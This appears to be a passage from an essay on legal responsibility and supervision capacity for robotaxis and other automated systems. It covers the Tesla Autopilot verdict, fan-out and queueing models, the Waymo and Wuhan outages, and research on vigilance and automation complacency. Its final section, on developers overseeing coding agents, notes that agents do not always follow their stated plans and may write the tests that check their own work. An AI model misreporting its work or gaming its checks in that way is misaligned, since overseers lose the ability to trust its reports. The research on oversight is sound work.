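In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla concluded that he was the sole cause of the injuries. Tesla presented this as an ordinary argument about causation, but it is very close to the doctrine of last clear chance, which the state gave up more than fifty years ago.

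On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's family. Tesla owed 33 per cent of that, or $42.57 million, in compensatory damages. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, all of it on Tesla. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

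Tesla would have owed more in compensatory damages under joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one liable party. The victims were not at fault, so Tesla could have owed all $129 million, less some credit for McGee's settlement. Florida has largely abolished that rule. It became unpopular there partly because of a 1987 case in which a jury found Walt Disney World 1 per cent at fault for a collision on one of its rides and the company had to pay 86 per cent of the damages.

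Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award.

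Part of Tesla's appeal concerns how its 33 per cent share of responsibility affects punitive damages. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the court starts from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit is $387 million and the $200 million punitive award can stand. Tesla says the court should start from the $42.57 million it owes, which would limit the award to $127.71 million. It also argues that the Constitution limits the award to $42.57 million, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

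McGee had only one car to supervise, a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and he was looking for his phone while the car was going 62 mph. The jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to the manufacturer. After that verdict, a company will find it hard to argue that a supervisor's mistake automatically clears it of responsibility.

The 67 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a remote supervisor's share should be. McGee owned the car, chose to turn on Autopilot, and was pressing the accelerator himself. No operating company assigned him 39 other cars or measured how fast he answered questions. A remote agent who answers a prompt has far less control and usually far less information, so both of the Restatement's factors would tend to produce a smaller share, though a supervisor who slept through a clear alarm might get a large one. The figure is also one jury's judgment,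 which other juries need not follow even if it survives the appeal.

Cummings said that Tesla had avoided responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat", and predicted that companies would have no scapegoat once cars really drove themselves. She may be too optimistic, since a company with remote supervisors can still blame them.

The case also shows how much apportionment depends on records. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain crash data, but an outside researcher recovered it. In October 2025, according to Electrek, the judge penalised the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla had earlier denied any cover-up. Without the recovered data, the jury would have known less about what the car detected, but it would still have known that McGee dropped his phone. When a company's records are missing, the human's mistake is often the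 best-documented cause, so the human's share is likely to be too high.

### Who pays when somebody cannot

When a jury divides responsibility by percentages, the victim may not collect all the money owed. Suppose a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, whose losses total $1 million. The jury finds the developer 50 per cent responsible for faulty software, the operating company 25 per cent for assigning too many cars to each supervisor, and the contractor that employs the supervisor 15 per cent because the supervisor ignored an alert. It finds the pedestrian 10 per cent responsible for crossing against a signal.

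The pedestrian bears $100,000 of the loss whatever happens, and recovers the other $900,000 if everyone can pay. If the contractor is insolvent, the recovery depends on the liability rule. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can still collect the full $900,000 from the developer, which may then seek contribution from the operating company. The two companies absorb the contractor's $150,000 share. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the pedestrian recovers $750,000.

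Courts have traditionally favoured victims in such cases. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* describes how judges came to presume joint and several liability simply because a victim had suffered one unified harm, and left defendants to prove their separate shares. Many American states have since moved towards several liability, and some use compromises. One spreads an insolvent party's share over everyone else who was responsible, including the victim. In this example, the pedestrian would take on 10/85 of the missing $150,000, or $17,647, and recover $882,353.

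The table shows what each party pays, assuming the developer and the operating company split the contractor's unpaid share two to one, in proportion to their own percentages.

| Situation | Developer | Operating company | Contractor | Pedestrian receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $500,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $900,000 |
| Contractor insolvent, joint and several liability | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
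| Contractor insolvent, several liability | $500,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Contractor insolvent, missing share spread over all | $588,235 | $294,118 | $0 | $882,353 |
| Operating company employs the supervisor | $500,000 | $400,000 | none | $900,000 |

In the last row, vicarious liability makes the operating company liable for the supervisor's 15 per cent as well as its own 25, so it pays $400,000. The pedestrian receives $900,000 under either rule as long as the two companies are solvent. The supervisor made the same mistake in every row, but under several liability, hiring an underfunded contractor saves the operating company $150,000 at the pedestrian's expense. A company that can leave part of the harm on others in this way is more likely to skimp on supervision.

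Several liability also gives the company a reason to exaggerate the supervisor's fault. If it persuades the jury to move five percentage points from its own share to the insolvent contractor's, it saves $50,000 and the pedestrian loses $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the same change can only shift costs between the company and the developer. Last clear chance would be even worse for the pedestrian. If the court treated the supervisor as the sole cause, the pedestrian would win a judgment for the full $1 million against a contractor with no money and collect nothing.

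Small differences in a percentage can have large effects. In Texas, a defendant generally becomes jointly and severally liable only if its share is greater than 50 per cent. If the developer in this example were exactly 50 per cent responsible, it would owe only its own share, and the pedestrian would recover $750,000. At 51 per cent, it could also have to pay the contractor's $150,000 share. A single percentage point is an uncomfortable basis for that decision, because five judges of the UK Supreme Court differed by twenty points over how to divide responsibility.

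For victims, apportionment works best when combined with a rule that they are paid first. Unlike an injured pedestrian, a developer or an insurer can wait for the contribution dispute to end and can investigate the contractor's finances before doing business with it. The usual objection is that a defendant with a tiny share may have to pay nearly everything, as Disney did. That is unfair, but companies in a robotaxi business choose their partners and can insist that each one carry insurance, which Disney could hardly demand of a guest on a ride.

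### Why the machine gets no share

Jurors might want to assign part of the responsibility to the car or the software agent, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did with the AI system that hacked bank accounts. But the law does not treat software as a person, so software cannot own money or owe damages. When driving software makes an error, a court looks for whoever made or maintained the software, just as it would look for whoever made or maintained a tram's brakes if they failed.

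The argument for this is moral as well as practical. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, observes that we generally think agents are culpable only if they have some grasp of moral matters. Most people do not think a dog that dirties a carpet is guilty of anything, for example. Many recent authors argue that current AI systems lack this grasp too. Future systems might have it, and the moral argument would then fail, but a culpable machine with no assets still could not compensate anyone.

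Since the shares must add up to 100, any points assigned to the machine would reduce another party's share. If the jury in the $1 million example moved 40 of the developer's 50 points to the car, the developer would pay $100,000 and the pedestrian would recover only $500,000 under several liability, even if every company were solvent. Developers would also profit from persuading juries that their systems act independently.

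In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. A robot with that status could hold an insurance fund and pay a share of the damages. But developers, operating companies or customers would have to finance the fund, so people would still be paying the machine's share. The main difference would be that they might owe nothing beyond the fund, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the idea.

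### Is blame a fixed sum?

A jury's percentages add up to 100 because there is one loss to divide. Moral blame does not seem to work this way. If two people plan and carry out a burglary together, neither deserves only half the blame that a lone burglar would.

Suppose a supervisor sleeps through an alarm and a car hits a cyclist. If nobody else was at fault, the supervisor's share is 100 per cent. If it then emerges that the developer had concealed a dangerous defect, a jury might reduce that share to 15 per cent, even though the supervisor did the same thing in both versions. Someone might judge the supervisor less harshly in the second version because the defect made the job harder, but another party's bad behaviour isn't an excuse in itself.

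Individual blame can also add up to less than the wrong people did together. Storrs-Fox cites the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite known risks. Many people made mistakes, but each may bear only a little blame because they contributed little, were under pressure, or understood little. He thinks only the British state, as a group, is fully culpable for the catastrophe.

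He extends this to organisations made up of humans and AI agents, but he holds that such a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action. This requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. If he is right, a company could arrange its fleet's supervisors so badly that the company itself was not culpable for what its machines did, which would be a strange result. The managers would still be to blame for the arrangement, and the company could still owe damages, since legal liability does not depend on this kind of culpability.

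Ordinary people do not treat blame as a fixed sum either. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, the ratings for a careless human and a careless machine could add up to well over 100 points. But people did seem to blame the machine somewhat less when a human was monitoring it. Requiring jurors to assign percentages that sum to 100 may strengthen this tendency, although Awad and colleagues did not test this.

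The objection is correct, then, but it applies mainly to treating legal shares as measures of moral blame. A supervisor's 15 per cent is a share of the damages. It can't settle whether an employer should dismiss the supervisor or a prosecutor should bring charges, because both decisions depend on how badly the supervisor behaved, and the percentage only compares that behaviour with everyone else's.

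The confusion has practical consequences in the Tesla appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This follows only if blame is a fixed sum. McGee could have behaved terribly and Tesla could still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Tesla has a better argument, which is that Florida reserves punitive damages for recklessness close to manslaughter and that Tesla's design met the industry standards of 2019. That argument depends on Tesla's own conduct.

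Tesla's reading of the limit on punitive damages has the same weakness. If McGee had driven somewhat better and the jury had put Tesla's share at 50 per cent, the limit would have risen from about $128 million to $193.5 million, although Tesla had designed the same car. Tesla replies that the alternative is also absurd, because a defendant 1 per cent responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation and could face $900,000 in punitive damages. That is a fair point about proportion, but a defendant whose own conduct was not reckless should face no punitive damages, whatever its share.

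## How many systems one person can supervise

In the $1 million example, the jury found the operating company 25 per cent responsible because it had assigned too many cars to each supervisor. A real jury would need to know how many is too many. Researchers have studied this for over twenty years, mostly with simulated robots and drones, and they usually start from a measure called fan-out.

### Fan-out

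Fan-out (FO) is the largest number of systems that one person can keep at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run by itself before its performance falls below that level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to restore its performance to that level.

Suppose a warehouse robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it runs, its supervisor has nine minutes free, which is enough to help nine other robots for a minute each. The supervisor then gets back to the first robot just as it needs help again, so the fan-out is ten. In general:

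FO = NT/IT + 1

In their 2004 conference paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of this formula with simulated search robots. They first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone and timing them, but the figures were too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust. Fan-out therefore depends on the supervisor's confidence in the machine as well as on what the machine can do.

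Olsen and Wood also divide interaction time into four parts: picking the robot that most needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expected the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grew. If so, every extra robot makes the supervisor slower to help all the others, and an interaction time measured with two robots will underestimate the time needed with ten.

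### Waiting for help

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment a system needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption. (Cummings is the robotics professor who later testified against Tesla in the Benavides case.) They added waiting time (WT), the time a system spends below the acceptable level before anyone starts to help it:

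FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each warehouse robot waits two minutes on average, the fan-out drops from ten to four.

A system may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because nobody has noticed that it needs help. The reason for the wait matters for blame. A long queue is usually evidence against whoever set the supervision ratio, since a supervisor who is busy with one system is not neglecting the others. An unnoticed problem looks more like the supervisor's failure, although the supervisor may have had too much to keep track of or a display that made the problem hard to see.

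The new formula is rough because it treats both kinds of waiting alike. The supervisor's time is wasted when nobody has noticed a problem, but when a robot is in a queue, the supervisor is busy helping another robot, so the formula counts some minutes twice. Waiting times also grow as a supervisor takes on more systems, so nobody can assume that the wait measured with four systems would be the same with ten. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

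### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

Each participant worked with one of four levels of automation, with three people at each level. At the lowest level, they read the drones' schedules from a text table. At the second, they saw the same information as a coloured timeline. At the third, the computer also warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. At the fourth, the drones armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required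 a new plan and one with 13.

A drone waited 35 seconds on average when it had to queue, and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed its problem. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits from queues and unnoticed problems to the formula, predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation.

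The fall was smallest at the highest level of automation, but it was still 36 per cent. At the third level, the computer's suggestions seem to have backfired. Participants spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and large queues built up late in the session.

Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was doing nothing else at the time. The time that problems waited unnoticed rose significantly when the number of events went from seven to 13. A supervisor who looks idle in the logs while a drone flies into danger may therefore have lost track of it because of the work the other drones had just created, though an employer might be tempted to call the lapse negligence.

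With three people at each level, the experiment could detect only large differences between levels, and the unnoticed waits varied greatly. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the 264-second figure does not predict what would happen in a real control room. The results are good evidence that a capacity estimate can be far too high if it ignores waiting, but they do not show how many drones a person can safely supervise, let alone how many cars.

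The balance between the two kinds of waiting is probably different for Waymo's agents, who are alerted only when a car requests help. A wait goes unnoticed when the car fails to detect that it needs help, and that wait can last until a passenger or a police officer complains. Once the car has sent its request, it waits only in the queue.

### Forty-three cars and one supervisor

The length of the queue depends on how often the cars request help. Waymo does not disclose this, so the rates here are hypothetical. Suppose one supervisor covers 43 cars, roughly Waymo's ratio in February 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car sends one request an hour, the supervisor spends 1,290 of the hour's 3,600 seconds answering requests, or 36 per cent of the time.

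If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time *S*, queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request:

*W* = *ρS* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises sharply.

| Requests per car per hour | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 8 seconds |
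| 2 | 72% | 38 seconds |
| 2.5 | 90% | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 3 | 108% | grows without limit |

At three requests per car, 129 requests arrive each hour and the supervisor can answer only 120, so the queue grows by nine an hour while requests keep arriving at that rate. The basic fan-out formula also puts 43 cars above the limit. A car that asks for 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes has a neglect time of 19.5 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 40. In practice the queue might level off, because a waiting car may not send more requests, but then some of the 43 cars would always be standing still.

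A supervisor can be overworked well before requests start to pile up. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Two requests per car per hour would put this supervisor just over that limit. To stay within it, the company could assign 84 cars at one request an hour, 42 at two, or 28 at three. The 70 per cent figure may not hold exactly for robotaxi supervisors, but they clearly need some spare time.

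The same arithmetic applies if the company changes the number of cars per supervisor. Doubling it from 43 to 86, at one request per car per hour, would also raise the load from 36 to 72 per cent and the average wait from 8 seconds to 38. A manager could reasonably accept those figures, but the supervisor would lose the spare capacity needed to absorb a bad day, and the average wait on ordinary days gives little warning of that loss.

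### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had such a day on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the confirmation requests came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog formed.

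Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some traffic signals were out by noon and that its cars operated for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests than usual to remote agents, who took longer to reply. Some cars waited for replies at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

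Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that this total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, and that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The city's account is less reassuring. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, spoke at a city hearing that The Voice of San Francisco covered in March 2026. She said her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. She also said city responders had to move many of the stalled cars themselves, whereas Waymo mentioned knowing of only two in its filing. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests.

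Nobody would have predicted any of this from averages. If each of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours. Seventy agents, the number Waymo had on duty two months later, would have worked a total of 770 hours between noon and 11 pm, so the dark signals would have taken up less than 8 per cent of their time.

So the total workload was probably not the problem. Many of the requests must have arrived close together, and an agent looking at a gridlocked junction may well need longer than 30 seconds. Perhaps only some of the agents were certified for that type of question. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the company may also have sorted and assigned its requests badly, since he has seen this problem elsewhere in the industry. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case,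 answering requests in the order they arrive may not free any cars, because the car at the front of the jam has to move first.

At the hearing, a Waymo manager said the company "takes full responsibility" for the poor communication that evening. The company seems fully responsible for the backlog too.

### When every car asks at once

The fan-out formula treats systems as independent, so a problem with one doesn't change the chance of a problem with another. This is often a fair assumption. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour for unrelated reasons, the agents receive about 50 requests a minute, and rarely more than 70. A team of 70 agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 140 a minute.

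A power cut can make hundreds of cars request help at once. If 800 cars do so, 70 agents need almost six minutes to answer them all, even if they have no other work. By then the first cars may have reached another traffic light without power and sent a second request. Floods, earthquakes, phone network failures and faulty software updates could cause similar surges. Years of data on the average number of requests may not show how a company would cope with a surge.

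A second mass failure happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road. Police attributed it to a "system failure", and an officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff had to go out to the cars, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic and that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. More supervisors might not have helped, since they can do little remotely if the fault prevents the cars from moving.

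These failures support holding the company responsible, because no supervisor can prepare for them alone. Smith calls conditions like those in San Francisco unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had urged emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants. Koopman and Cummings argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

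Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests for help from its cars. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so its cars need less help there. One of its product directors said that cars in a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should work well in the next power cut but will help less in an emergency Waymo has not anticipated, which is why the city supervisor Bilal Mahmood also wants the company to be able to call in many more staff.

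### Rules about ratios

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to run without a safety officer on board if the city government approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, compared with Waymo's roughly 70 agents.

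The two jobs differ, however, because the Chinese officers must be able to take control of a car in an emergency, and someone who may have to drive cannot cover many cars at once. Human Progress reports that the rule has since loosened and that the original ratio reflected worries about taxi drivers' jobs as well as safety. A proposed national standard would limit what remote assistants may do. It would allow them to help in situations the car cannot handle, such as collisions and malfunctions, and when passengers ask, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

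The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California's new rules, which took effect in April 2026, require companies to train their remote assistants and enable them to immobilise a car. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these duties in detail but mentions no ratio of assistants to cars. Since July, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

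A limit on response times adjusts to how often the cars need help, because a company whose cars need it more often has to hire more people to meet the limit. This makes it better in one respect than a fixed ratio. One supervisor for every three cars is wasteful if the cars hardly ever need help, and one for every 40 may be reckless if they need it every few minutes. But California's limit covers only calls from emergency services, not requests from the cars. It also regulates only speed, so a company could meet it with agents who answer quickly but wrongly.

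California also requires companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for an agent, and then drives on, does not count. Over 96 per cent of the stops in the San Francisco power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, so nearly all of them would not have appeared in these reports.

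### How capacity could rise

Companies have good reason to expect one person to cover more systems in future, because better software needs help less often. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen substantially. If each car sent a request once every ten hours instead of twice an hour, a supervisor who is busy 70 per cent of the time could cover 840 cars instead of 42.

Human Progress takes Waymo's staffing as proof of progress, arguing that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations by themselves. This is a good argument against the claim that the cars are secretly driven by remote control, but it does not show that 70 agents are enough. Waymo chose how many people to employ, and a company can choose too few.

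Sharing cars among a team of supervisors also reduces waiting. Suppose 70 supervisors each had 43 cars of their own and were busy 72 per cent of the time. About 72 per cent of requests would come from a car whose supervisor was already helping another. If the same 70 people shared all the cars, as Waymo's agents do, they would be just as busy, but fewer than one request in a hundred would wait, because somebody would nearly always be free. Certification makes Waymo's real pools smaller than this, but the advantage is still large.

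Neither shared teams nor better software helps much with a surge in requests. Shared teams work because most cars don't need help at the same moment, but in a power cut many of them do. Better software can make a surge harder to handle if the company responds by employing fewer people. If 42 cars each send their supervisor a request at once, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the supervisor has 21 minutes of work, and with 840 cars the work takes seven hours.

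A company can reduce the number of cars on the road when its remote staff are too busy. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This policy is sensible because it lets the ratio of cars to staff change with the workload.

The number of supervisors also matters less if a system can wait safely. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks should still be safe if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. But a car that stops in a live traffic lane holds up everyone behind it. Smith argues that a car may belong in a lower category of automation than robotaxi companies claim if it does this where a human driver would not.

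If a programmer takes five minutes to answer a software agent's permission request, the agent usually loses only those five minutes. But the programmer may also have to review the finished work. Suppose each agent works for an hour and produces changes that take 15 minutes to read properly. The fan-out is then 60/15 + 1, or five, so a programmer who runs 20 such agents cannot be reading everything they produce. Faster agents would make this worse, because they would shorten the neglect time but not the reading time.

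### What would settle a safe ratio

A regulator or a court would need several kinds of data to judge a ratio of cars to supervisors, and the companies already hold most of it. The most basic is the number of requests per car in each hour, including the worst hours. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. The regulator or court would also need the full range of answer times, since a few very long requests can hold up many short ones. Finally, it would need a record of how long cars waited and whether they were blocking traffic.

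None of this would show whether the answers were right. To find that out, a company would have to compare agents' error rates when they are busy and when they are not. It could run something like the 50-agent test on requests with known answers, varying the workload at random. If mistakes became more common above a certain load, the company would have a limit based on its own agents and questions, which would be much better than borrowing the 70 per cent figure from other kinds of work. The same test could also show whether agents do badly when they have too little to do.

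The company would also have to review a sample of trips in which the cars sent no requests for help, to find out how often they should have. A low number of requests can mean that the software is good, or that it fails to detect its own mistakes. The company would have to rehearse a surge as well, for example by sending the agents on duty as many simulated requests as a blackout would cause and timing how long they took to clear the queue.

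These results could let a court judge a staffing decision by what the company knew at the time. Otherwise, the court has to rely on whatever the company discloses after something goes wrong. Waymo, for example, at first claimed that even the number of stops during the San Francisco power cut was confidential, then released it three weeks later.

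## Whether supervisors notice and judge well when they are needed

Even if a company hired enough supervisors that no car ever waited in a queue, they might still overlook or misjudge problems. Psychologists began studying such failures during the Second World War, because Royal Air Force radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. The research matters for blame because most people in the experiments were trying to do well, so their results suggest how much anyone can fairly expect of a supervisor.

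### Long watches and rare targets

Norman Mackworth described his wartime research in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last.

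Mackworth's volunteers had no other task to distract them, and laziness is a poor explanation for their decline too. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, reviews evidence that people find such watches demanding even when almost nothing happens. A supervisor who misses one event in the third hour of a watch may therefore be worn out rather than careless. But most of the decline came early, and the volunteers still caught nearly three jumps in four at the end, so Mackworth's results do not excuse a supervisor who simply stopped watching.

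Waymo's remote agents avoid most of this problem because a request tells them when to look. They may still look too briefly, since people search less thoroughly for things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* by having participants look for tools among overlapping everyday objects, a simplified version of checking luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

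Some of those misses were hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for the misses that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12 per cent.

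This could be relevant to the Austin school bus case. If Waymo's cars usually recognise active signals without help, the buses they send to remote agents for a decision may mostly be parked or out of service. An agent who had answered "No" to the last fifty such questions would be primed to answer "No" again. This is only a possibility, because Waymo has not published how often "Yes" is the right answer, but the company could check quickly.

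### Trusting a machine that usually works

People also check a machine less once they have come to trust it. The standard review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), includes among its main evidence an experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to step in whenever the system missed a fault.

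Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout noticed only about a third of its failures. Those whose automation alternated every ten minutes between working well and working badly noticed 82 per cent. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, so the first group could have seen the faults too. They missed them because they had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

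Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that this complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with simple practice. A supervisor checking one of 40 systems always has 39 others to watch. They also report that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning.

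Good automation therefore creates the conditions in which its supervisor is least likely to catch a failure. A company does very little to change this by telling supervisors to stay alert.

### Catching up with the situation

A supervisor who notices the problem still has to understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with different levels of help from an expert system, a program that recommends answers. The five levels ranged from no help to a system that made every decision. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

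People who had worked with full automation were slower at first than people who had always decided for themselves. They took in the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had kept some part in the decisions lost less of this understanding. A supervisor can therefore see all the right information on the screen and still be slow to grasp what is going wrong.

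Driving researchers have measured how long recovery takes. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over from an automated car. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, lasting one to 20 seconds, and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Longer clips helped people judge the cars' positions only up to about seven to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

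Those times make watching 40 video feeds look even harder. Two seconds per feed may be enough to spot an obvious obstruction, but is too short to work out who is moving where. At seven seconds per feed, a full rotation takes four minutes and 40 seconds. If a hazard appears suddenly, the chance that the supervisor is already looking at that car is one in 40.

Remote supervisors also depend on cameras and a network. *Teleoperation* (Neumeier and colleagues, 2019), a simulator study with 28 people, found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made remote driving worse. *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007), a review of earlier work, reports that a narrow camera view hides what is to the side and makes distances harder to judge. It also reports that when the delay exceeds about a second, operators tend to make a small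 movement, stop, and wait to see the result.

Delay matters less when an agent only answers questions, but the image the agent sees can still go out of date. A vehicle at 30 mph travels about 13 metres in a second, and a bus driver can extend a stop arm while the agent is looking at an image that shows it folded.

Waymo's agents should do better than the volunteers in these experiments, since they see similar scenes every day and usually face a narrow question. They also usually reply within seconds, which is reassuring if the questions are easy. But if some questions require an understanding of moving traffic, agents may answer before they have understood the scene.

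### Developers and their coding agents

A programmer supervising a software agent can usually take the time to read the code it writes, which is an advantage over supervising a car. But programmers often read only part of the code.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They put more effort into preparation, such as listing files the agent must never delete, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting a large job into small pieces. Then they reviewed the result.

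That review relied on shortcuts. Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well, so they checked its work least there. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

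Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible volume of material. That seems right about skimming, but some of the other habits are harder to defend. Agents do not always follow their plans, and a developer who also lets the agent write the tests is relying on it to check its own work. One of the 17 read and approved every line, because coworkers made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. So thorough review is possible for some developers on some projects, though it takes more time.

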